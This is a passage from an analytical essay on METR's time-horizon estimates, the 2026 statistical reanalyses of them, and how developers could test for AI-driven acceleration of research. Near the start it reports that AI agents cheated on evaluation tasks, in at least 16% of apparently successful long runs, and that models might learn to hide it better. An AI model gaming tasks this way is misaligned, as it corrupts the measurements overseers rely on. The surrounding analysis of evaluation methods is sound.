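| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The first and last estimates differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Seven months earlier, counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success had added only half a doubling to its estimate.

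METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable because a model that reads the answer hasn't shown that it can solve the task. But the model might have been able to solve it without cheating, so the standard method probably gives too short a horizon for a model that cheats whenever it can. Leaving out the attempts with cheating seems fairer, but it left METR without any data for several of the long tasks it needed most. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

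It instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The conclusion may well have been right, but an assessment that assumes the trend has continued can't provide evidence about whether progress has sped up.

Cheating is a problem for the earlier results too. METR's progress report for March to June found that agents had cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. METR searches for cheating with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several people review the flagged runs. Any cheating they miss makes the horizon too long. If newer models cheat more, or hide it better, the error grows over time and the doubling time comes out too short. According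 to METR, the amount of cheating also depends on the instructions, so rewording the tasks could change the trend.

### Why METR couldn't just add longer tasks

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If half the attempts failed, as in METR's original study, each usable completion time could cost up to twice that. Lee also doubted that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to attempt such tasks, since some would have to leave their jobs for several weeks.

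Scoring is just as difficult. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* gives writing a ten-line function as an example of a one-minute task, which a program can easily check. An eight-hour task usually involves design choices that are harder to score. A month of work, according to the same source, is likely to involve talking to the people who want the software or writing code that others can maintain. METR's tasks are all self-contained, and none involves talking to a person. Kwa thought this made it unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. It could describe an AI that does a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or one that does it without any help.

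Another drawback of tasks that a program can score is that AI companies can train on similar ones. To avoid overstating what models can do in practice, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than those training tasks, which Kwa considered hard.

Some very long tasks are easier to make. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. The agent's work is easy to check against the original program's output. Agents could already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. But METR found that agents were much weaker on work that needs strategic judgement than on work where progress is easy to check. If METR had extended its suite mainly with tasks like those in MirrorCode, the horizons of the newest models would have jumped, and the doubling time would have fallen again without any change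 in the models.

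## 2026: what statistical reanalyses found

METR calculates a model's time horizon from roughly 1,800 attempts at its tasks. In 2026, several researchers reanalysed the same attempts using other reasonable statistical choices. Their estimates of the horizon differed a lot, but their estimates of the doubling time differed much less. The doubling time is less reliable over short periods, which matter most for an acceleration threshold.

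### METR's own check

In early March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. Later that month, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explained the mistake in a note for METR and looked for other choices in the analysis that might matter as much.

METR's logistic curve has two numbers for each model: the horizon and the slope, which is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to pick the pair that made the observed results most likely. Until March, its software instead picked the pair that maximised

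10 · (log-likelihood) − (slope)²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term penalises steep slopes. Statisticians often add penalties like this, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to pull its slopes towards zero. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow.

Flattening a curve moves the horizon in opposite directions for strong and weak models because the curve tilts around the middle of the data. Opus 4.6 passes most of the tasks, so its 50% point is at the long end, and flattening moves it towards even longer tasks. A weak model's 50% point is at the short end and moves towards even shorter tasks. Correcting for the flattening cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed the 50% horizons of earlier ones less.

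The mistake had therefore made growth look slightly too fast. If GPT-4's horizon is left at 3.5 minutes, the correction reduces the number of doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 from 8.0 to 7.7 and lengthens the doubling time over those three years from 133 days to 138.

Barry also found that a model's failures on very easy tasks can lengthen its 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as heavily against the fit as a failure on one with a predicted 50% chance, so these rare failures make the fitted curve shallower. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The fall in the 50% horizon must be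 an artefact of the curve, because the changed results were strictly better.

One remedy is to give all models the same slope. METR's formula for the log-odds of success is *a* − *b* · log2(*t*), where *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. With a shared slope, each model keeps its own *a* but *b* is the same for all of them. Barry compared this with about a dozen other approaches by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting a model's results on it from the rest. The shared slope predicted best, which suggests that the differences between METR's separate slopes are mostly noise.

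With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two have the same doubling time. This removes an oddity in METR's figures for early 2026, where Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. The table shows the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 under each analysis.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's fit before the correction | 14.5 hours |
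| METR's corrected fit | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | 8.4 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |

The highest figure is twice the lowest, and all of them are well inside METR's 95% interval of 5 to 61 hours. Barry thought the choice of tasks, which the interval covers, added more uncertainty than any of these choices. But nearly all the alternatives give a shorter horizon than METR's fit, so 12 hours is probably too long.

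The last row leaves out the 15% of tasks that METR has published. This changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench machine learning problems. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry considered the scores legitimate. Still, a handful of tasks produced a large part of the jump between the two models. These tasks are also the most like AI research, so leaving them out would be strange for anyone interested in research speed.

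### Errors in task lengths

Barry was least sure about the effect of errors in the human times. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's unaided estimates fall within a factor of four. With errors this large, the longest recorded times are likely to be too long. That would inflate the horizons of the strongest models, which depend on the longest tasks.

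Because the existing errors in the task lengths can't be removed, Barry added random errors of increasing size, measured how far the horizon rose, and extended that relationship back to zero error to get the adjustment in the table. The adjustment cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. This figure is very rough, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

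The adjustment makes little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it mainly lowers the end of the trend. The doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 rises from 138 days to 151. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, which came out only six months apart, it rises from about 104 days to 166. To measure the current rate of progress, a developer has to use a short recent period, over which an error in the newest model's horizon can look like a large change in speed.

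### Is progress steady, speeding up or about to stop?

A month before Barry's note, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compared METR's straight-line fit, which assumes a constant doubling time, with three curves.

Moss used item response theory, which exam boards use to jointly estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions. Here the models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. Longer tasks are harder on average, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss then assumed that the models' ability rises with release date along one of the four lines, and calculated when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work.

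| Assumed growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (constant doubling time) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (steadily accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

All four curves fit the existing results about equally well, so the data were consistent with a doubling time that stays the same, one that keeps getting shorter, and one that is about to become infinite. A rate test is supposed to tell these cases apart, but it could not do so with these data. The only hint of a direction came from the power law, which can bend either way and bent upwards, towards faster growth, when fitted to the data.

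Kwa replied that METR had data back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the older models badly. Moss added those models and still found little difference in fit. The longer record has a visible bend in 2024, which no single smooth curve follows well. Moss considered fitting two straight lines that meet at the bend but did not, so this analysis doesn't test the simplest account of the speed-up, that the doubling time changed once and then stayed constant.

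*Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that AI capabilities are not growing exponentially. It fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds that the fastest growth is in the past. Moss's results are a good reason not to put much weight on this finding, since a curve that levels off can fit past data as well as one that accelerates. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time also shows no sign of a slowdown.

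### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. The claim rests on how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times longer.

Suppose a model has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on a task of average difficulty for its length, but half the tasks of that length are easier, with odds 16 times better, and half are harder, with odds 16 times worse. The model succeeds on 98% of the easier tasks and 20% of the harder ones, an average of 59%. The harder tasks lower the average more than the easier ones raise it, because a success rate of 80% can't rise by more than 20 points. The model would average 80% only on much shorter tasks. If it instead has even odds on a task of average difficulty, it succeeds on 94%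 of the easier tasks and 6% of the harder ones, which still averages 50%, so this spread in difficulty doesn't shorten the 50% horizon.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 48 seconds on randomly chosen tasks, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. Moss took METR's figure to describe tasks of average difficulty, but Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. Moss accepted having described METR's method incorrectly, but doubted that METR's 80% figure corresponds exactly to either definition.

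I think the claim of a tenfold error is probably wrong. Barry had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as *long* as METR's for recent models. He attributed the difference to Moss's inclusion of tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. If METR guesses four hours for a one-hour task, the task looks surprisingly easy for its length, and Moss's model treats the estimation error as real variation in difficulty.

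The dispute undermines a level test at 80% reliability. For one recent model, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the candidate horizons were about 5, 42 and 110 minutes, a range of four and a half doublings. The dispute matters far less for the doubling time, because switching definitions changes all the models' horizons by a similar factor. In Moss's forecasts, the switch delayed the arrival of a one-month horizon by 11 to 20 months.

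But a different definition of success can also change the slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human contractors. On this definition the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The reason is that people also fail more often on longer tasks. If human log-odds fall by *c* with each doubling of task length, and a model's fall by *b*, the gap between them closes by only *b* − *c* per doubling. An improvement in the model therefore moves the crossing point *b* / (*b* − *c*) times as far as the 50% point. The two doubling times differ by a factor of 3.6, which is what this formula gives if the human slope is about 72% of the model's. I wouldn't trust the human failure rate enough to use this definition, because METR's contractors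 had an incentive to give up early on hard tasks. Still, any threshold has to be stated with a definition of the horizon, because these two definitions give rates that differ more than threefold for the same models.

### How hard a task is for AI

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Writing for METR in January, Kwa suggested that a more flexible curve would be better, but METR wanted its method to be easy to understand. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tried a more flexible curve in October with 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

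They start from Barry's version with a shared slope and replace the human time with a difficulty, *d*:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · *d*

*d* = *f*(log2(*t*)) + family effect + task effect

The number *a* is the model's ability. The function *f* converts the time a task takes a human into how hard tasks of that length are for AI on average. It can bend but never go down, so longer tasks are never easier on average. In METR's curve, *f* is a straight line. The family effect allows a group of similar tasks to be unusually hard or easy, and the task effect does the same for a single task.

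Nguyen and Fithian also account for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. A model succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of tasks, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore contain much less information than eight independent results.

The fitted *f* is mostly close to a straight line, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, barely harder for AI than one that takes 3. The model's 50% horizon is the human time at which *f* equals *a*/*b*, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot where *f* is nearly flat.

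Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings. As a made-up example, suppose that *f* rises a fifth as steeply on the flat stretch as elsewhere, and that ability improves at a constant speed that normally doubles the horizon every six months. On the flat stretch, the horizon would double every 1.2 months. It would go from 3 minutes to 30 in four months, then take 20 months to reach 5 hours.

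A rate test that counts every doubling as equal would report a fivefold acceleration as the models entered the flat stretch, and an equally sharp slowdown as they left it. Research would have gone at the same speed throughout. The general relationship is

doubling time = *b* · (steepness of *f*) / (speed at which *a* rises)

so a shorter doubling time can mean that ability is rising faster or just that the models have reached a flatter part of *f*.

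This is a serious objection to treating doublings as equal, but it applies less to METR's published horizons than one might expect. METR fits a straight line through the flat stretch, so a model's horizon depends on its results across the whole suite, not only on tasks near its 50% point. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than their own corrected horizons were.

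METR's chart in effect plots ability, measured in hours. This makes it useful for testing the rate of progress, because each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about the same gain in ability. On Barry's figures for the shared slope, one doubling multiplies a model's odds of success on any given task by about 1.8. It is still an assumption that a gain of this size always takes the same amount of research.

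A more accurate horizon could therefore make the rate test worse. By METR's measurements, the best models' horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024, a range that covers most of the flat stretch. If a developer used 2024 as its baseline period, as OpenAI does, and measured it with corrected horizons, baseline growth could look unusually fast and hide a later acceleration. Plotting ability directly would be better for this test.

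There is decent evidence that the bend in *f* is real. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizon estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The straight and bent versions nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch matters for the baseline but hardly affects the horizons of recent models.

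### Uncertain human times

Moss, like Nguyen and Fithian, took the recorded human times as given, while Barry could only estimate very roughly how much the errors in them matter. In November, Ofir Reich, who posts as ErnestScribbler (2026), calculated how uncertainty in those times affects the horizons and the doubling time in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Some tasks have only one or two successful human attempts, and others have none.

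The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation Reich tried, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

At 131 days per doubling, an error of that size could make a level test trigger about five months early or late. The error would not change the doubling time unless it differed between short and long tasks, and even then the difference would have to be large to matter over several years. For example, if failed attempts added 28% to the oldest horizon and 47% to the newest, the trend would gain only 0.2 doublings.

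A change of up to 10% is small compared with an acceleration threshold of 2, though not always negligible. In the worst case, if the baseline doubling time moves 10% one way and the recent one moves 10% the other, the true value of a measured multiplier of 2 could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4. That is unlikely, since most errors in the human times would push both in the same direction. More importantly, a trend over several years can change little even when the trend over six months changes a lot, as Barry's adjustment for errors in task lengths illustrates.

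ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the measured doubling time. Suppose the people timed on ten-hour tasks finished them twice as fast as the people timed on ten-minute tasks would have. A task recorded as ten hours would then have taken the people who did the short tasks 20 hours. Measured against the same kind of person, the step from ten minutes to ten hours would be 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be 112 days.

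This would be a larger change than any Reich found, and it would mean progress has been faster than METR reports. It is also quite plausible, because METR needs skilled people for its hardest tasks and counts only the attempts that succeed. METR should be able to check this by comparing how the same people did on tasks of different lengths, and Reich has asked it for the data.

### Why the slope may not carry over

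On METR's current tasks, the estimated doubling time changes little under most statistical models. Moss's straight-line fit gives 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, which matches METR's estimate of 131 days since 2023. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a smaller independent analysis, fitted several kinds of curve and found doubling times of 121 to 130 days for the 50% horizon and 111 to 121 days for the 80% horizon. Estimates of a single model's horizon in hours are less reliable and are likely to be wrong by a factor of two.

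But these analyses all use METR's tasks and human times, so their agreement is no evidence that other tasks would give the same slope. Changing the task suite in January shortened the doubling time for the same models by 21%, twice as much as any of Reich's variations. METR described the trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian's model helps explain how this can happen. The doubling time depends on the steepness of *f*, and *f* describes a particular set of tasks. If METR's next set of long tasks got harder for AI only half as quickly with each doubling of human time, the measured doubling time would be half as long, even if the models' ability kept rising at the same speed. They warn that *f* could be unusually flat or steep for tasks longer than the present ones, and that fitting a straight line would not reveal it.

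To find out, METR would have to test the same models on the old and new tasks and plot difficulty against human time for both. This is hardest to do well for long tasks, because few models complete them and METR has timed few people on them.

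## November 2026: longer tasks and a 3.6-month doubling time

On 20 November 2026, METR published new estimates based on much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. They call this similar to earlier trends, but it is about half of METR's original estimate of seven months, so someone using that as a baseline could conclude that AI progress has nearly doubled in speed.

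### Longer tasks, mostly with estimated times

The new tasks, TH2, take people up to 200 hours. The longest tasks in TH1.1 took about 30 hours, and METR had warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with TH1.1. METR also added more open-ended tasks, some of which a program can't score.

Only three of the TH2 tasks have formal human baselines, so the lengths of the other tasks are estimates. Cost is one obstacle to timing people. At METR's minimum pay, a single attempt at a 200-hour task would cost at least $10,000.

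If these estimates are as rough as METR's earlier ones, which were usually within a factor of four of the true length, a task listed as 100 hours could plausibly take 25 to 400 hours. Random errors partly cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around METR's horizons by only 14%. A consistent error in the longest tasks would be worse because it would not cancel out.

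A rough calculation from two models shows how much errors in the time estimates for long tasks could change the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4.9 hours on TH1.1. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the horizon doubled three times in ten months, or once every 3.3 months. But if the estimates for week-long tasks are double the true time, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 20 hours, and the horizon doubled only twice, or once every 4.9 months, which is at the slow end of METR's interval.

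This calculation mixes two task suites and ignores every other model, so it cannot replace METR's fit. But it shows that a twofold error at one end of the scale can change a doubling time measured over ten months by about half.

### Reaching 200 hours in July 2027

Kinniment and colleagues also give a naive extrapolation in which the trend continues and the horizon reaches 200 hours, the length of the longest tasks, in July 2027.

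The new trend would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about June 2027. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate in the original paper was mid-2029, and Moss's straight-line forecast, which used METR's earlier tasks, was September 2028.

The new trend, which doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 200 hours in mid-July 2027, implies a task horizon of about 57 hours at the end of 2026. That is between Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026, which were 24 hours (made in January) and more than 100 hours (made in March). The comparison is loose because she was forecasting results on METR's software tasks, but her March forecast seems to have been somewhat too high.

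The date when the horizon reaches 200 hours is uncertain by several months. From 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon has to double 2.3 times, which would take until about February 2027 at the fast end of METR's interval and until late August at the slow end.

METR may be unable to measure the horizon accurately well before it reaches 200 hours. With TH1.1, measurements became unreliable at about half the length of the longest tasks. If the same proportion holds for TH2, the limit is around 100 hours. The trend reaches that near the end of March 2027, about one doubling before it reaches 200 hours. METR would then have only four months after publishing the new estimate to collect good data on newer models.

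A task suite that is useful only briefly is also a problem for tests based on the level of the time horizon. The May 2026 critique of OpenAI's threshold proposed a halt at a horizon of 334 hours. On the new trend, models would pass that level around October 2027, but the longest tasks in TH2 are well short of it. METR would need longer tasks to establish that a model had passed it.

### Costlier tasks of the same length

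Models did worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones that take people just as long, but the doubling times were similar for both. Kwa and colleagues had found a similar pattern for messier tasks.

This helps a rate test, since it suggests that progress isn't confined to the cheapest tasks. It helps a level test less. If the horizon on costly tasks were a quarter of the horizon on cheap ones, it would be two doublings behind. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the two horizons would reach the same threshold about seven months apart.

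Even for a rate test, the mix of cheap and costly tasks has to stay the same as tasks get longer. An evaluator with a limited budget might fill the long end of a suite with cheap tasks. In the same hypothetical example, a model's measured horizon would gain up to two extra doublings as it moved from the costly short tasks to the cheap long ones. If it gained both in one year, the horizon would double 5.3 times instead of 3.3, and the measured doubling time would be about 2.3 months instead of 3.6. The error would arise even though the trends on cheap and costly tasks are similar, because it comes from switching between them.

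### Tasks that need judgement

Some of METR's new tasks test judgement when the model gets no quick feedback on whether it is right. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers score the result. This is closer to research than most of METR's earlier tasks, since the model has to decide what is worth measuring and how. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

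Press accounts of the evaluation-design task make the models sound weaker than METR does. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use. METR itself calls the best results "borderline-useful". Both articles also report that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade of "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Most likely, the best designs came close to something METR would use, but none was clearly good enough.

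Models have therefore improved at designing evaluations, but these grades can't show whether the improvement is speeding up. That would require results from at least three dates on a scale with equal steps. There are only two grades, a year apart, and it is unclear whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is the same size as the next one, from borderline designs to good ones.

More data may not solve this soon. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are much harder to study, and especially to quantify, and that he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. The suite also has only a few such tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

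Progress on judgement will probably differ from progress on coding. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite.

The difference matters for research speed because researchers need both kinds of skill. Suppose AI does all the easily checked work, which makes up 60% of the total, and none of the rest. In Kwa's simple model of AI research, labour on the remaining tasks then grows 2.5-fold, which speeds up software progress by about 21%. After that, the horizon on easily checked tasks could keep doubling every 3.6 months without speeding up research any further.

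### Has progress become twice as fast?

The table shows several earlier doubling times divided by METR's new one, to test for a twofold acceleration. The ranges are calculated from the new estimate's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, with each earlier doubling time treated as exact.

| Baseline | Baseline doubling time | Acceleration multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 1.9 | 1.4 to 3.3 |
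| Kwa and colleagues, revised version, 2024 models | 143 days | 1.3 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| TH1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.2 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| TH1, models since 2024 | 109 days | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| TH1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

Depending on the baseline, the speed of progress has nearly doubled, stayed the same or fallen. All five baselines are METR's published estimates, so a developer could defend any of them. If a developer's promise refers only to "historical rates", the developer can choose a baseline after seeing the results.

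Newsroom America and Faisal add to the confusion over baselines by writing that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, as METR confirmed in January, and four months is closer to the later estimates for recent models. Compared with four months, the new doubling time of 3.6 months gives a multiplier of only 1.1, so a reader of either article would see almost no acceleration.

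The uncertainty in the new estimate is just as big a problem. The fastest rate in METR's interval is 2.3 times the slowest, a bigger difference than the twofold acceleration the developer is trying to detect. Relative to the seven-month baseline, a twofold acceleration means a doubling time of 3.5 months, about three days shorter than METR's central estimate. Treating the interval as a normal distribution, a rough approximation, gives about a 45% chance that progress has at least doubled in speed relative to that baseline, and about a 2% chance relative to the 131-day baseline.

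A developer would therefore have to say in advance how much evidence it needs. If it acts whenever it can't rule out a twofold acceleration, it would act now on the seven-month baseline and arguably on the 131-day one, where the top of the range is almost exactly 2. If it waits until the whole interval is above 2, it would not yet act on either baseline. With an interval this wide and a seven-month baseline, the central estimate would have to fall to about 2.2 months, an estimated multiplier of 3.2, before the slow end of the interval reached the twofold threshold.

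The data are more useful for ruling out very large accelerations. Even a doubling time of 2.1 months gives a multiplier of only 3.3 against the seven-month baseline. If OpenAI's fivefold threshold were defined by time horizons, the new estimate would be good evidence that models had not reached it.

The right baseline depends on what the developer wants to detect. If the developer is worried that evaluators can't keep up with new models, the seven-month baseline is reasonable, because it counts faster progress from any cause. If the developer wants to know whether AI is speeding up research, the 131-day baseline seems better, because it already includes much of the gain from reasoning models. A multiplier of 1.2 against that baseline is weak evidence of any acceleration.

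The change of tasks could explain even the drop in doubling time from 131 days to 3.6 months, which is about 16%. METR's switch to TH1.1 had shortened the doubling time by 21%. A fair comparison would calculate the old and new rates on the same tasks.

This is difficult because old models fail almost all the long tasks. On METR's earlier tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. If its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its odds on a 100-hour task are about 1 in 1,500, so testing it on such tasks would provide almost no information about how fast models were improving in 2023. Under the same assumption, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 3.6 hours, would succeed on roughly 8% of 40-hour tasks, which METR could measure with many attempts. METR could therefore use the new long tasks to measure a baseline that starts in 2025, but by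 then the horizon was already growing much faster than the seven-month trend.

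## November 2026: METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

Two weeks before publishing the new time horizons, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR based this on a measure of progress other than time horizons, which show much less of a speed-up over the same year.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's acceleration threshold is also a factor of two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force since July 2026 under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other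 inputs.

This wording is more precise than OpenAI's or Google's. The baseline has to be the fastest sustained rate, so a developer can't make its acceleration look larger or smaller by picking a convenient year. The word "expect" lets the threshold take effect before the data confirm a speed-up, which helps with the lag in any rate test. Deciding how long a rate has to last to count as sustained, and when AI began to contribute much, still takes judgement.

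In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its August risk report, it had said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

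METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public statement was defensible, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was.

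### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

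Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion.

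Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern if faster progress is the danger, but the redactions also leave the public with the least access to the evidence that would best show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) suggested in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress ask to see the full report.

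METR told readers that they would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team wasn't unanimous about the twofold estimate, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different figure. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

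### Twice the progress on a different scale

The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare models even after they have mastered some of the benchmarks. Progress is the number of points gained per year.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. The past year's gain would have taken roughly two years at the earlier rate.

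METR's baseline is the average over 19 months, but other accounts describe it differently. Cotra compares the past year with the twelve months before it, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working about twice as fast as a year ago. Anthropic's policy requires the *fastest* sustained rate as the baseline, so if the company had a slow stretch within those months, the multiplier for the threshold would be lower than 1.9. METR listed an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its estimate could be too high.

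The 95% interval for the 1.9 estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed. For example, improving from 80% to 90% on a benchmark shows a large gain in ability if the remaining questions are far harder than the others, and a small gain if they are only slightly harder. Different assumptions gave multipliers from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

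Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR concludes overall, based partly on the redacted evidence, that the rate on well-specified tasks is around twice the historical one. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the historical rate. This range is a judgement, separate from the statistical interval for AECI, and it includes values well below Anthropic's threshold.

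### Did time horizons speed up as well?

If research at Anthropic sped up in October 2025, its models' time horizons should have started doubling faster too. METR's published horizons allow a rough check. On the original task suite, the horizon rose from 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It doubled every 3.8 months (5.5 doublings in just under 21 months), over almost the same period as METR's AECI baseline.

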